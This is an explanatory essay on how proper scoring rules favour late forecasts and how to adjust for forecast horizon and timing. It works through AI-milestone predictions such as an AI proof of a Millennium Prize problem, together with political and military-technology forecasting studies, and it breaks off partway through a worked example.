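# Scoring early and late forecasts of AI milestones and incidents

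## Why do ordinary scores favour late forecasts?

Forecast scoring turns a stated probability and a later outcome into a number, so that people can compare forecasters by their records. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace its beginnings to meteorology. Forecasting websites and research groups now score forecasts of when an AI system will reach some milestone, or whether one will cause a certain kind of accident. Some people make these forecasts years ahead with little evidence, while others wait until a few weeks before the end, when most of the answer is known. Later forecasters usually look better on ordinary scores.

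A recent case from mathematics shows the difficulty. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven hard problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up".

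A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, about this prospect. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and a quarter gave less than 30%. For 2030, the experts' median was only 20.4%, and the figure for the panel's superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, was 20.5%. Both 2030 figures appear in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with one of the superforecasters, Dan Mayland, who gave 40%. The panel answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, according to LEAP (2025), and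 the interview was published after the first results came out that November.

We can compare these forecasters with an imaginary latecomer. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the final week, in which the company heard rumours on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved, set its own agents to work, and had a proof on 5 September. Someone who heard the same rumours could have forecast 95% on 3 September.

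### The terms, worked through on the example

A probability forecast gives a defined event a probability between 0% and 100%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the beginning of 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. His forecast looks good in hindsight, but nobody can score it because "might" doesn't specify a probability.

The horizon, or lead time, is the time between making a forecast and the event or deadline that settles it. The latecomer's horizon was two days, and the panel's was about a year.

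Resolution, the official settling of a question, may not match what has happened. As Mayland reads LEAP's question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. In early December 2026, Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not seek the prize. On Mayland's reading, the September proof cannot produce a Yes before September 2028. Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and gave a 2% chance of a Yes by the 2027 deadline, which should earn a nearly perfect score. Someone who had foreseen the proof to the week and answered 95% for 2027 would score very badly.

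Other questions on the same subject are also easy to misread. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, has a question titled *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). It requires an AI working on its own and a peer-reviewed publication, so the crowd's 26.5% for a date before 2030 is a forecast of a different event. Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, a play-money market, has the end of 2028 in its title but closes at the end of 2027.

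A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen. Mayland's interviewer suggested a rate of one solution every 25 years, since mathematicians had settled just one of the seven problems after 2000. A constant yearly chance of one in 25 gives about an 18% chance of a solution within any five years. Mayland preferred to count from when the problems first arose, on average about a century ago, which gives a yearly chance of one in a hundred and a five-year chance of about 5%. Neither estimate accounts for AI, and the choice of starting date alone makes them differ by a factor of more than three.

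The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for Yes and 0 for No, so lower is better. Suppose, setting the Clay institute's rules aside, that the 2030 question resolves Yes. Mayland's 40% then scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Some organisations also add the squared gap for No, which doubles every score, but the numbers below use the one-term version. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which for Mayland is ln 0.4 = −0.92. A perfect forecast scores zero and all others score below zero, so higher is better.

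| Forecaster | Date | Solution by 2030 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | August–September 2025 | 20.4% | 0.634 | −1.59 |
| Mayland | After the November 2025 results | 40% | 0.360 | −0.92 |
| Imaginary latecomer | 3 September 2026 | 95% | 0.0025 | −0.05 |

By either score the latecomer wins easily, having shown no talent beyond hearing the right gossip.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting true beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die. If the score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome (six or not six), a forecaster who honestly gave a six 17% would average 0.72, while one who lowered the figure to 5% would average 0.80, so the dishonest forecast would score better. Under the log score, the same two forecasts average −0.45 and −0.54, so the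 honest one scores better. But a proper rule only rewards forecasters for honestly reporting what they believe at the time, and doesn't adjust for one forecaster knowing more than another.

### Better information, better score

Take an event with a 10% chance. An early forecaster knows that and nothing more, and always answers 10%. A tenth of the time the event happens and the Brier score is 0.81; otherwise it is 0.01. The expected score is

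0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

A later forecaster sees a signal before answering. It appears a fifth of the time, and after it the event has an even chance. Without it the event never happens. So the later forecaster says 50% after the signal and 0% otherwise, and expects

0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.05.

The log score gives the same order, about −0.33 for the early forecaster and −0.14 for the later one.

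Neither of them has made a mistake. Over 1,000 such questions the early forecaster says 10% every time, and on average 100 of the events occur. The later one says 50% about 200 times, and 100 of those occur; the other 800 times the answer is 0% and nothing happens. Both have perfect calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a calibration check cannot tell them apart. The gap of 0.04 is the average squared distance between their two forecasts:

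0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.04.

The Brier score always favours the later forecaster on average when that forecaster knows everything the earlier one knew and both reason perfectly. The advantage equals the average squared change in the forecast due to the news.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved the general version. Suppose one forecaster knows everything another knows and perhaps more (statisticians call the two information sets nested), and suppose each states the correct probabilities given what they know. Write F for the smaller set of information, G for the larger, P with a subscript for the forecast based on each, Y for the outcome and S for a score that works as a penalty. Then

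E[S(P_G, Y)] ≤ E[S(P_F, Y)]

for every strictly proper score, meaning one under which the honest answer is the only best answer. The two sides are equal only if the extra information never changes the forecast.

Krüger and Ziegel (2018) point out in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* that forecasts made at different times are an important practical case of nesting. Someone who forecasts on Friday can know everything that was public on Monday. The paper's theorem covers a family of scores that, for Yes-or-No questions, includes both the Brier score and the log score, so switching between them will not remove the late advantage.

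A simulation by Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology shows how large the effect can be. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, they generated failure times for 10,000 products, each the sum of three random waiting times. One forecaster knew none of the waiting times in advance, another knew the first, and a third knew the first two. All three used what they knew perfectly. Their average log scores, expressed as penalties so that lower is better, were 2.275, 1.858 and 0.992 respectively.

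The same simulation included two forecasters who knew the first two waiting times but had the wrong distribution for the last, so that one expected failures too soon and the other too late. They averaged 1.290 and 1.429, both better than the forecaster who knew only the first waiting time but made no mistakes. A forecaster with more information can therefore score better despite worse reasoning, and sometimes despite very large errors. In the 10% example, the later forecaster could give any probability from 6% to 94% on seeing the signal and still expect a better Brier score than the early one.

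Real forecasters do not always meet the theorem's conditions. A late forecaster may not know something that an early one knew, and then a later date does not guarantee an advantage. Mayland, for example, had expected the panel to take more account of Hassabis's remark. He allowed that the Clay institute's fine print might explain the lower forecasts, but added that "we aren't all forecasting on the same information" and that somebody who had never seen the remark would probably approach the question very differently.

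### How little one question can prove

The theorem also applies only to averages. In the 10% example, the early forecaster still scores better on one question in ten, when the signal appears but the event doesn't happen. Scores vary so much between questions that it takes about 90 independent questions for the expected gap of 0.04 to reach twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for ruling out luck.

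Overconfident forecasts are especially likely to score well on single questions. Metaculus gives the example of an event with an 80% chance, on a scale where a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one 100. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not, while a forecast of 99% earns +99 or −564. The 99% forecast therefore scores higher four times out of five, but it averages −34, against +28 for the honest forecast of 80%. Anyone who looks at a single resolved question will probably see the overconfident forecaster ahead, and Metaculus calls scores on individual questions "not very informative".

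An easy question can also make every forecaster look skilled. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa gave Metaculus users a deadline of July 2025, and a crowd of 73 put the probability at 1%. No AI system solved one in time, so the forecast earned a Brier score of 0.0001. That is far better than Mayland's 0.36, but it doesn't show that the crowd had a deeper understanding of AI and mathematics.

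The September 2026 proof is also a single outcome. It could have happened whether its true chance a year earlier was 20% or 90%, so it is only mild evidence for Mayland's forecast over the median panellist's. Adding more AI questions helps less than it would if they were independent, because a single jump in mathematical ability can settle a dozen of them the same way. Metaculus typically changes the weight of a tournament question that is highly correlated with others.

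### What credit is for

Anyone who corrects scores for a forecast's date has to decide what the credit for forecasting early is meant to do, and people want at least three things from it.

Scorers who want to measure skill fairly need to adjust for the date of each forecast. The natural way is to compare it with the probability that a crowd, a simple rule or a base rate gave on the same day. Mayland's 40% against the superforecasters' 20.5% comes close to such a comparison, though the interview appeared later than the survey. The latecomer's 95% would need a benchmark of forecasts by other people who had heard the rumours, and it might look ordinary against them. The dated forecasts of an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad need same-day benchmarks too.

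Organisers may want people to forecast early, in which case the score should reward earlier forecasts. Metaculus has used coverage for this purpose in its tournaments. Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had a prediction standing. Time-weighted scores can also encourage early forecasts.

Or they may want to reward forecasts that are useful to someone who must act. Suppose that in autumn 2025 a university could spend one unit of money preparing its mathematics department, which would save it four units if AI solved a Millennium problem by 2030. Preparing is worth the money if the probability is above 25%, so the university would prepare if it relied on Mayland's 40% but not if it relied on the panel's 20.4%. A forecast of 26% would have led to the same decision as 40%, despite a much worse Brier score (0.55). The 95% forecast of 3 September 2026 would have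 come too late to help if preparing takes a year.

A single score probably cannot do all of this. Someone who copies the crowd's forecast on the day a question opens, and keeps copying it, earns every bonus for earliness without showing any skill or telling the university anything new. An expert who joins in the last month and beats everyone else active that month has shown skill, but too late to help the university. Ranking the two together requires deciding how much accuracy a month's notice is worth. A fair measure of skill should give no credit for early notice once the benchmark accounts for the date. For the university, the value of notice depends on how long its preparations take, and it would differ for other users.

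The choice of proper score still matters when forecasters make mistakes. Taggart and colleagues also scored their forecasters with the continuous ranked probability score, which amounts to a Brier score added up over every possible deadline. On the log score, the well-informed forecaster who expected failures too late had beaten the faultless but less informed one. On the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, the well-informed forecaster did worse, with 1.001 against 0.949. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such reversals can persist even with unlimited data, and that the only way round them is to pick the score that suits the use.

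## How much harder is it to forecast years ahead?

To compare a forecast made five years ahead with one made five weeks ahead, we need to know how much accuracy people normally lose over the longer horizon. The largest body of evidence on short horizons comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. Forecasters could update their answers until a question closed. As information came in, their accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate, so they were only about 3% overconfident overall.

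More information doesn't always help. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Individual foresight* that forecasters can be overwhelmed by news or mistake noise for a signal, though they too conclude that forecasting usually gets easier as the end of the forecast period approaches.

In the tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, so their greater ability more than made up for the extra 200 days. But the tournament can't show how accuracy changes over many years, because its questions had horizons of a few weeks to several months (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021). The European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which Himmelstein, Budescu and Han use in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (2023),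 reaches several years ahead, but only for a few economic indicators.

### Why distant questions can look easier

Public forecasting websites have longer records on a wider range of subjects, and at first sight their forecasts seem more accurate when made further ahead. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* (Dillon, 2021) covers 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, where hobbyists record predictions and judge the outcomes themselves.

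| Time to resolution | Predictions | Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The expected score in the last column depends only on how close the users' probabilities were to 0% or 100%. A calibrated forecaster who always says 80% expects a score of 0.16, and one who always says 90% expects 0.09. The actual score improved by 0.022 between the top and bottom rows, and the expected score improved by 0.020. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from people giving more extreme probabilities on distant questions. Dillon suspects they were answering different kinds of question.

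A difference in base rates is enough to produce this pattern. If a share p of events happens and a forecaster always states p, the average Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Always forecasting the base rate gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 when the base rate is 50%, and 0.09 when it is 10%. Many long-lived questions ask whether something dramatic will happen, and the answer is usually No, so forecasting a low probability scores well.

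Metaculus's scores also mix the effect of distance with a change in the questions. When 1,710 of its questions had resolved, its community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.092 at resolution, 0.112 a month before and 0.145 a year before. The score was 0.133 three years before resolution, apparently better than at one year, and 0.278 five years before, worse than always saying 50%. But only 334 questions had been open long enough to have a one-year forecast, 57 to have a three-year forecast and eight to have a five-year forecast, so the five-year score means very little. Longer-lived questions also resolved Yes somewhat less often.

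The averages can be misleading. For example, an imaginary website might have 100 short-lived questions with a base rate of 50% and 100 long-lived ones with a base rate of 10%.

| Average Brier score | 5 years ahead | 100 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived questions | – | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Long-lived questions | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| All questions | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.105 |

On both kinds of question, forecasts improve as the end approaches. Yet in the bottom row, forecasting 100 days ahead looks much harder than forecasting five years ahead, because the average includes the short-lived questions only at 100 days. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Dillon considers it a very plausible explanation of the PredictionBook scores. An earlier analysis that Dillon drew on supports this explanation. It compared successive forecasts on the same PredictionBook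 question and found that the later ones were more accurate.

Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question removes the difference in base rates, so it is the better way to measure how accuracy falls as people forecast further ahead. It can't measure how well people would have done on long-range questions that nobody asked or that haven't resolved yet.

### How weather services handle lead time

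Weather services largely avoid the problem because they forecast the same days at every lead time. On 1, 5 and 9 June, for example, a service predicts the weather for 10 June. Later it averages the scores of all its one-day forecasts, all its five-day forecasts and so on. Each average covers the same dates, so a difference between them reflects the lead time.

The services also need a benchmark, since some seasons and places are easier to forecast than others. For probability forecasts they often use climatology, the long-run frequency of an event at that place and time of year. A common skill score is

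skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ benchmark's Brier score).

A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who merely matches the benchmark gets 0.

A weather service that measures its skill at every lead time can express progress in days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, compares predicted and observed departures from the seasonal normal in the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up, and tracks how many days ahead the correlation between the two stays above 80%. Over recent decades weather services have gained roughly a day per decade, so a six-day forecast is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. The superforecasters' 200 days are the same kind of comparison, but between groups of people instead of decades.

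### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful study of much longer horizons. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts.

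The researchers chose variables that change slowly but not too slowly, and left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was obvious. They compared specialists with well-educated generalists, and both with a rule that always gave the base rate for the period. This rule had an unfair advantage, because they calculated the base rates from what later happened.

| Topic and horizon | Base rate | Brier score of base-rate rule | Specialists | Generalists |
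|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Between 5 and 25 years, the forecasters' error on border questions grew by 0.09. The base-rate rule's error grew by 0.08, so most of the increase may not reflect a loss of forecasting skill. The questions were about whether something would happen at any time within the period, so the base rate rises with the horizon. This makes distant questions look harder, the opposite of what happened on PredictionBook.

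Measured against the base-rate rule, skill on borders was about 33% at 5 years, 36% at 10 and 12% at 25. The nuclear specialists' skill was about 67% at 10 years and 50% at 25. Their 5-year scores are too small to give a reliable ratio after rounding. Skill fell at longer range, but at least on borders, most of the loss came after the first ten years.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by the same researchers, uses a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. As the forecast horizon lengthened from 5 to 25 years, the nuclear specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On questions about borders,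 AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

By this measure, the specialists were better at sorting countries 25 years ahead than the generalists were at 5 years. Specialist knowledge gave no advantage in forecasting border changes. In one of the commentaries, the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that this is because nuclear proliferation has more regular causes. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for all sorts of local reasons.

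The nuclear result rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, although they count as five events among 42 questions because Tetlock asked about two of them in both years. The specialists gave these countries a 71% to 75% chance on average over 25 years, and the generalists gave them 51% to 54%. The specialists also gave Iran 52%, and Iran didn't test a bomb. When the researchers rescored the forecasts for an imagined arms race in which Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya all got nuclear weapons, everyone scored much worse, although the specialists stayed ahead. Tetlock and colleagues admit they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

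They nevertheless extended the decay to 50 and 100 years, using the curve

Brier score at t years = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/α)^−β),

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data. The curve starts at zero, on the assumption that people know the present, and rises towards 1. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the ratio of the score to its distance from 1 by the same amount. For the nuclear specialists, going from 0.02 at 5 years to 0.05 at 25 implies a factor of about 1.5 per doubling, and hence a score of roughly 0.07 at 50 years and 0.11 at 100. On the researchers' own fit, the border forecasters would do no better than a constant 50% soon after 50 years.

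This is a weak basis for a general adjustment, because the fit uses only three horizons and there are no data to test its shape beyond 25 years. The curve can also rise above 0.25, the score a forecaster with no information can always get by saying 50%.

### Military technology after 20 to 30 years

Vague wording can make old technology forecasts impossible to score, even though they might seem closer to AI, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, tried to address this with a panel of assessors. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a research report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged, from public information, whether each technology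 existed anywhere in the world. A technology counted if it was a tested and qualified system, or a product on sale or in experimental use. Each statement got a mark from 0 to 1, with some partial credit.

The average mark was 0.76. Statements about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti conclude that long-term technology forecasts "can be quite accurate".

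This accuracy can't be compared with that of the political forecasts because the statements had no probabilities. Kott and Perconti even changed claims that a technology was possible if research went well into plain statements that it would be available. If we treated every statement as a 100% forecast, an average mark of 0.76 would mean a Brier score of about 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. This would unfairly penalize writers who had hedged, but it is also unfair to give them full credit for certainty they never expressed.

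We also have no base rate to show whether 0.76 is impressive, because we don't know how many of the technologies that looked plausible in the 1990s existed by 2020. In Tetlock's study, for example, someone who answered No to every nuclear question would have been right 88% of the time after 25 years. Kott and Perconti also didn't count the technologies that arrived but that none of their sources had predicted. They say this is perhaps a "far more profound limitation" than the difficulties of judging.

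Success rates in other technology studies depend heavily on how each study defines success. Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Each forecast named a year and succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of that year. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a 20-year forecast by six, so the longer forecasts did worse despite a wider allowance. Kott and Perconti accepted any arrival before the deadline, however early. Much of the gap between 14% and 76% may come from asking when something will happen instead of whether it will have happened by a certain year.

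### Can a decay curve be carried over to AI?

Kott and Perconti cite a review by Albright of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright explained that computing was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. AI forecasts based on similarly steady trends might also be accurate over long horizons.

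A change in the speed of progress reduces the accuracy of long forecasts far more than short ones. Suppose a milestone is ten units of progress away and the field advances two units a year. The milestone should arrive in five years. If progress doubles in speed after the first year, the remaining eight units take two years and the milestone arrives in three. A forecast for the next six months would be unaffected, but the answer to "will it happen within four years?" would change from No to Yes. A decay curve measured during steady progress would not account for this. Tetlock and colleagues likewise expect accuracy to decay faster when base rates become volatile, and suggest that people who forecast best in calm periods may be especially vulnerable to such changes.

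Information about some AI subjects also goes out of date faster than information about others. AI Impacts gives the example of weather, where knowledge is out of date within days, and climate, where it lasts for decades. A forecast of which company will have the leading model next spring is probably more like the weather case than a forecast of computing costs is. The existing AI scores aren't enough to establish how fast accuracy falls, and even their overall level is disputed. Metaculus rejects a claim that its Yes-or-No forecasts on AI were "near chance", saying the claim depends on a small subset of questions or a doubtful benchmark.

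A forecast's horizon can be uncertain until the event happens. In the Millennium Prize example, LEAP's experts were looking more than four years ahead, to 2030, but the proof came after about one year. A scorer who applied a decay curve would have to choose between the time to 2030 and the time to the proof. Using the time to the proof would give forecasters less allowance for difficulty just because the event came early.

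A scorer therefore can't use a curve from politics or weather to decide how many points a five-year AI forecast deserves. Measuring a curve for AI would require successive forecasts on many of the same AI questions, scored at fixed distances from their deadlines. In the meantime, a same-day benchmark partly adjusts for difficulty without assuming how fast accuracy declines.

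## How should changing forecasts be averaged over time?

Most forecasting platforms let people revise their answers until a question closes, so a scorer has a series of probabilities for each question. The simplest approach is to score only the last one. People often judge election forecasters this way, by the numbers they publish on the morning of the vote. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests that forecasts from three to five months earlier would test skill better. Averaging over the life of the question includes these earlier forecasts, but the scorer then has to decide what to enter for the days before a forecaster joined and how much each day should count.

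### Four kinds of average

Schuler and colleagues compare four averages, all built from the same daily error. On day t it is

e(t) = Σ (f − o)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gives to an answer, o is 1 if that answer proves true and 0 if not, and the sum covers all the answers. On a Yes-or-No question this is twice the one-term score used so far, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5.

The plain Brier average is the forecaster's mean daily error over the days on which they had an active forecast, so days before they joined don't count.

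The mean daily Brier score averages a forecaster's daily scores over all the days the question was open. For each day the forecaster had no forecast, it uses the average score of everyone who did.

The ignorance-prior Brier score also covers every day, but it assigns days without a forecast a score of 1 − 1/C, where C is the number of possible answers. This is the score for giving every answer equal probability, and it equals 0.5 on a Yes-or-No question.

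The time-weighted Brier score fills missing days in the same way and gives later days more weight:

Σ w(t)e(t) ÷ Σ w(t).

With linear weights, w(t) = t, so day 4 counts four times as much as day 1.

Suppose a question is open for four days, and the people who forecast on the first two days have an average error of 0.60.

| Forecaster | Probability on the true answer, days 1–4 | Plain average | Mean daily | Ignorance-prior | Linear weights |
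|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Cleo | none, none, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Dev | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Cleo and Dev gave the same probabilities on days 3 and 4, and Dev also gave cautious but useful ones on days 1 and 2. Yet under the plain average, Cleo's error is less than an eighth of Dev's, only because Cleo waited. Dev does better than Cleo on the other three scores.

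The mean daily score still leaves some reason to wait. A forecaster who expects to do worse than the others today can wait and receive their average score, which usually improves as the others learn more. Submitting the others' average forecast would be better still. If two people give the true answer 20% and 80%, their errors average 0.68, but a forecast halfway between them has an error of 0.50. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average.

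Under the ignorance-prior score, an honest forecaster has no reason to wait. Someone who believes an event has probability p expects a daily error of 2p(1 − p), which is never more than the 0.5 given for a day without a forecast. The drawback is that, on questions about rare events, the score can also reward people for joining early without any insight. Someone who always states a base rate of 10% expects an error of 0.18 a day, compared with 0.5 for not forecasting.

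All four averages carry the last forecast forward until the forecaster changes it, so they measure diligence as well as judgement. A forecaster who checks the news daily can outscore one with better judgement who checks it monthly. This is reasonable if users rely on the current forecast, but less so if someone wants to hire the forecaster with better judgement and pay for daily updates.

### Should late errors count for more?

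Ana began badly and corrected the mistake, while Ben began well and then moved the wrong way. With equal weights both score 0.65. Linear weights give

Ana: (1 × 1.28 + 2 × 1.28 + 3 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.02) ÷ 10 = 0.40,

Ben: (1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.02 + 3 × 1.28 + 4 × 1.28) ÷ 10 = 0.90.

Schuler and colleagues think Ana has shown more foresight. They argue that forecasting usually gets easier as a question nears its end, so a late error is stronger evidence of poor skill than an early one. Someone who was right early on but wrong once the question got easier was probably just lucky at first.

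They also answer the objection that early accuracy should count for more because people often have to act early. They say that only forecasts based on real skill will consistently help a manager, since a lucky early forecaster will be unlucky on later questions. Decision-makers also often reverse a good early decision after a worse late forecast.

The argument about luck is strongest for a single question. Over many questions, a forecaster like Ben will sometimes be wrong early as well, and an equally weighted average will include those errors. Weighting late forecasts more heavily could still help if early scores are mostly noise, but it could hurt if nearly everyone gets the last days right and only the early days separate good forecasters from bad ones. The argument also concerns only skill, not the value of early notice.

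Increasing the weight on late days also reduces the penalty for missing early ones. In the four-day example, Cleo trails Dev by 0.09 on the ignorance-prior score but by only 0.05 with linear weights.

The size of this effect depends on the weights. Schuler and colleagues suggest four shapes for the weights, each matching a different pattern of information arrival. The percentages below follow from their formulas for a question open for 90 days.

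| Weights | Example of the pattern | Share of weight on last 45 days | Share on last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | 50% | 1% |
| Square root | Election result as the votes come in | 64% | 2% |
| Linear | Share price at the end of the day | 75% | 2% |
| Logistic | Business decision announced partway through | 98% | 2% |
| Exponential | Football match decided by a last-minute goal | Almost 100% | 63% |

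With exponential weights, the last five days receive more than 99% of the total weight. A forecaster could ignore the question for 12 weeks with almost no effect on their score, so this version hardly differs from scoring only the final forecast.

### What the simulation and the tournament found

Schuler and colleagues simulated tournaments in which they knew how good each forecaster was, to find out which average measures skill best. Each tournament had 200 forecasters and ten Yes-or-No questions lasting 90 days. The researchers varied how information arrived (four patterns), how often forecasters delayed strategically (two rates) and how often they delayed for other reasons, such as being busy (two rates). They ran 1,000 trials of each of the 16 combinations. Strategic delayers made their first forecasts in the second half of the 90 days, and other delayers made theirs in the first half.

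In all 16 conditions, the timing-aware scores tracked true skill better on average than the plain Brier average did. The differences among the timing-aware scores were small, although the linear, square-root and logistic versions varied less from trial to trial. Matching the weights to the actual pattern of information made little difference. The advantage over the plain Brier average grew when forecasters answered more questions or the questions lasted longer.

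Much of this advantage came from the researchers' assumption that skilled forecasters delay less, with medium-strength correlations between skill and delay. Late arrival was therefore itself a sign of low skill, which the time-weighted scores reflected. When the researchers reran the simulation with those correlations set to zero, the linear, square-root and logistic scores had no advantage over the other three averages. The simulation supports penalising delay where delay goes with low skill, but it doesn't show whether the two go together among AI forecasters. A busy AI researcher may well join late for reasons unrelated to judgement.

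Schuler and colleagues then applied the scores to the geopolitical tournament in which the Good Judgment Project competed from 2011 to 2015. The data contained 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions, which stayed open for 112 days on average. They regressed the scores on one another, obtaining coefficients that they liken to correlations. The coefficients were 0.63 to 0.69 between the plain average and the timing-aware scores, and 0.94 to 1.00 among the timing-aware scores. The coefficient between the ignorance-prior score and the linear time-weighted score was 0.99, not significantly different from 1.

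Filling in the missing days changed forecasters' relative scores a good deal, but the choice of weights hardly mattered. If the gaps are filled sensibly, weighting every day equally would lead to almost the same conclusions as using linear weights.

Filling the gaps changed a well-known result from earlier research, that short training courses in probability and working in teams made forecasters more accurate. Schuler and colleagues found a small benefit on the plain average but none on the timing-aware scores. They suggest that participants may have started later because training and organising a team take time.

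They nevertheless recommend linear weights as the default, partly because that score showed the largest advantage for teams of superforecasters. The coefficient for these teams was −0.85, which was 0.07 stronger than with the ignorance-prior score and 0.29 stronger than with the plain average. This is modest support, because superforecasters differed from other participants in ways besides skill, such as working in special teams. The researchers also did all their analyses on the same data, without testing the recommendation on a new tournament.

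### Questions that can end early

All these averages assume that the scorer knows in advance how long the question will stay open, which isn't true of many AI questions. "Will an AI system do X by 2030?" can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline, but No only at the end. Averaging over the days such a question is open encourages forecasters to exaggerate.

Suppose a question covers two periods, and the event has a 20% chance of happening in each period if it hasn't happened already. The true chance at the start is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. A forecaster gives a probability p at the start of the first period and can revise it at the start of the second. Three things can happen:

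| Outcome | Chance | Weight of the first forecast if only open periods count | Weight if both periods always count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in period 1 | 20% | 1 | ½ |
| Yes in period 2 | 16% | ½ | ½ |
| No | 64% | ½ | ½ |

If the scorer averages only the open periods, the first forecast contributes this much to the expected Brier score (in the one-term version again):

(0.20 × 1 + 0.16 × ½)(1 − p)² + (0.64 × ½)p² = 0.28(1 − p)² + 0.32p².

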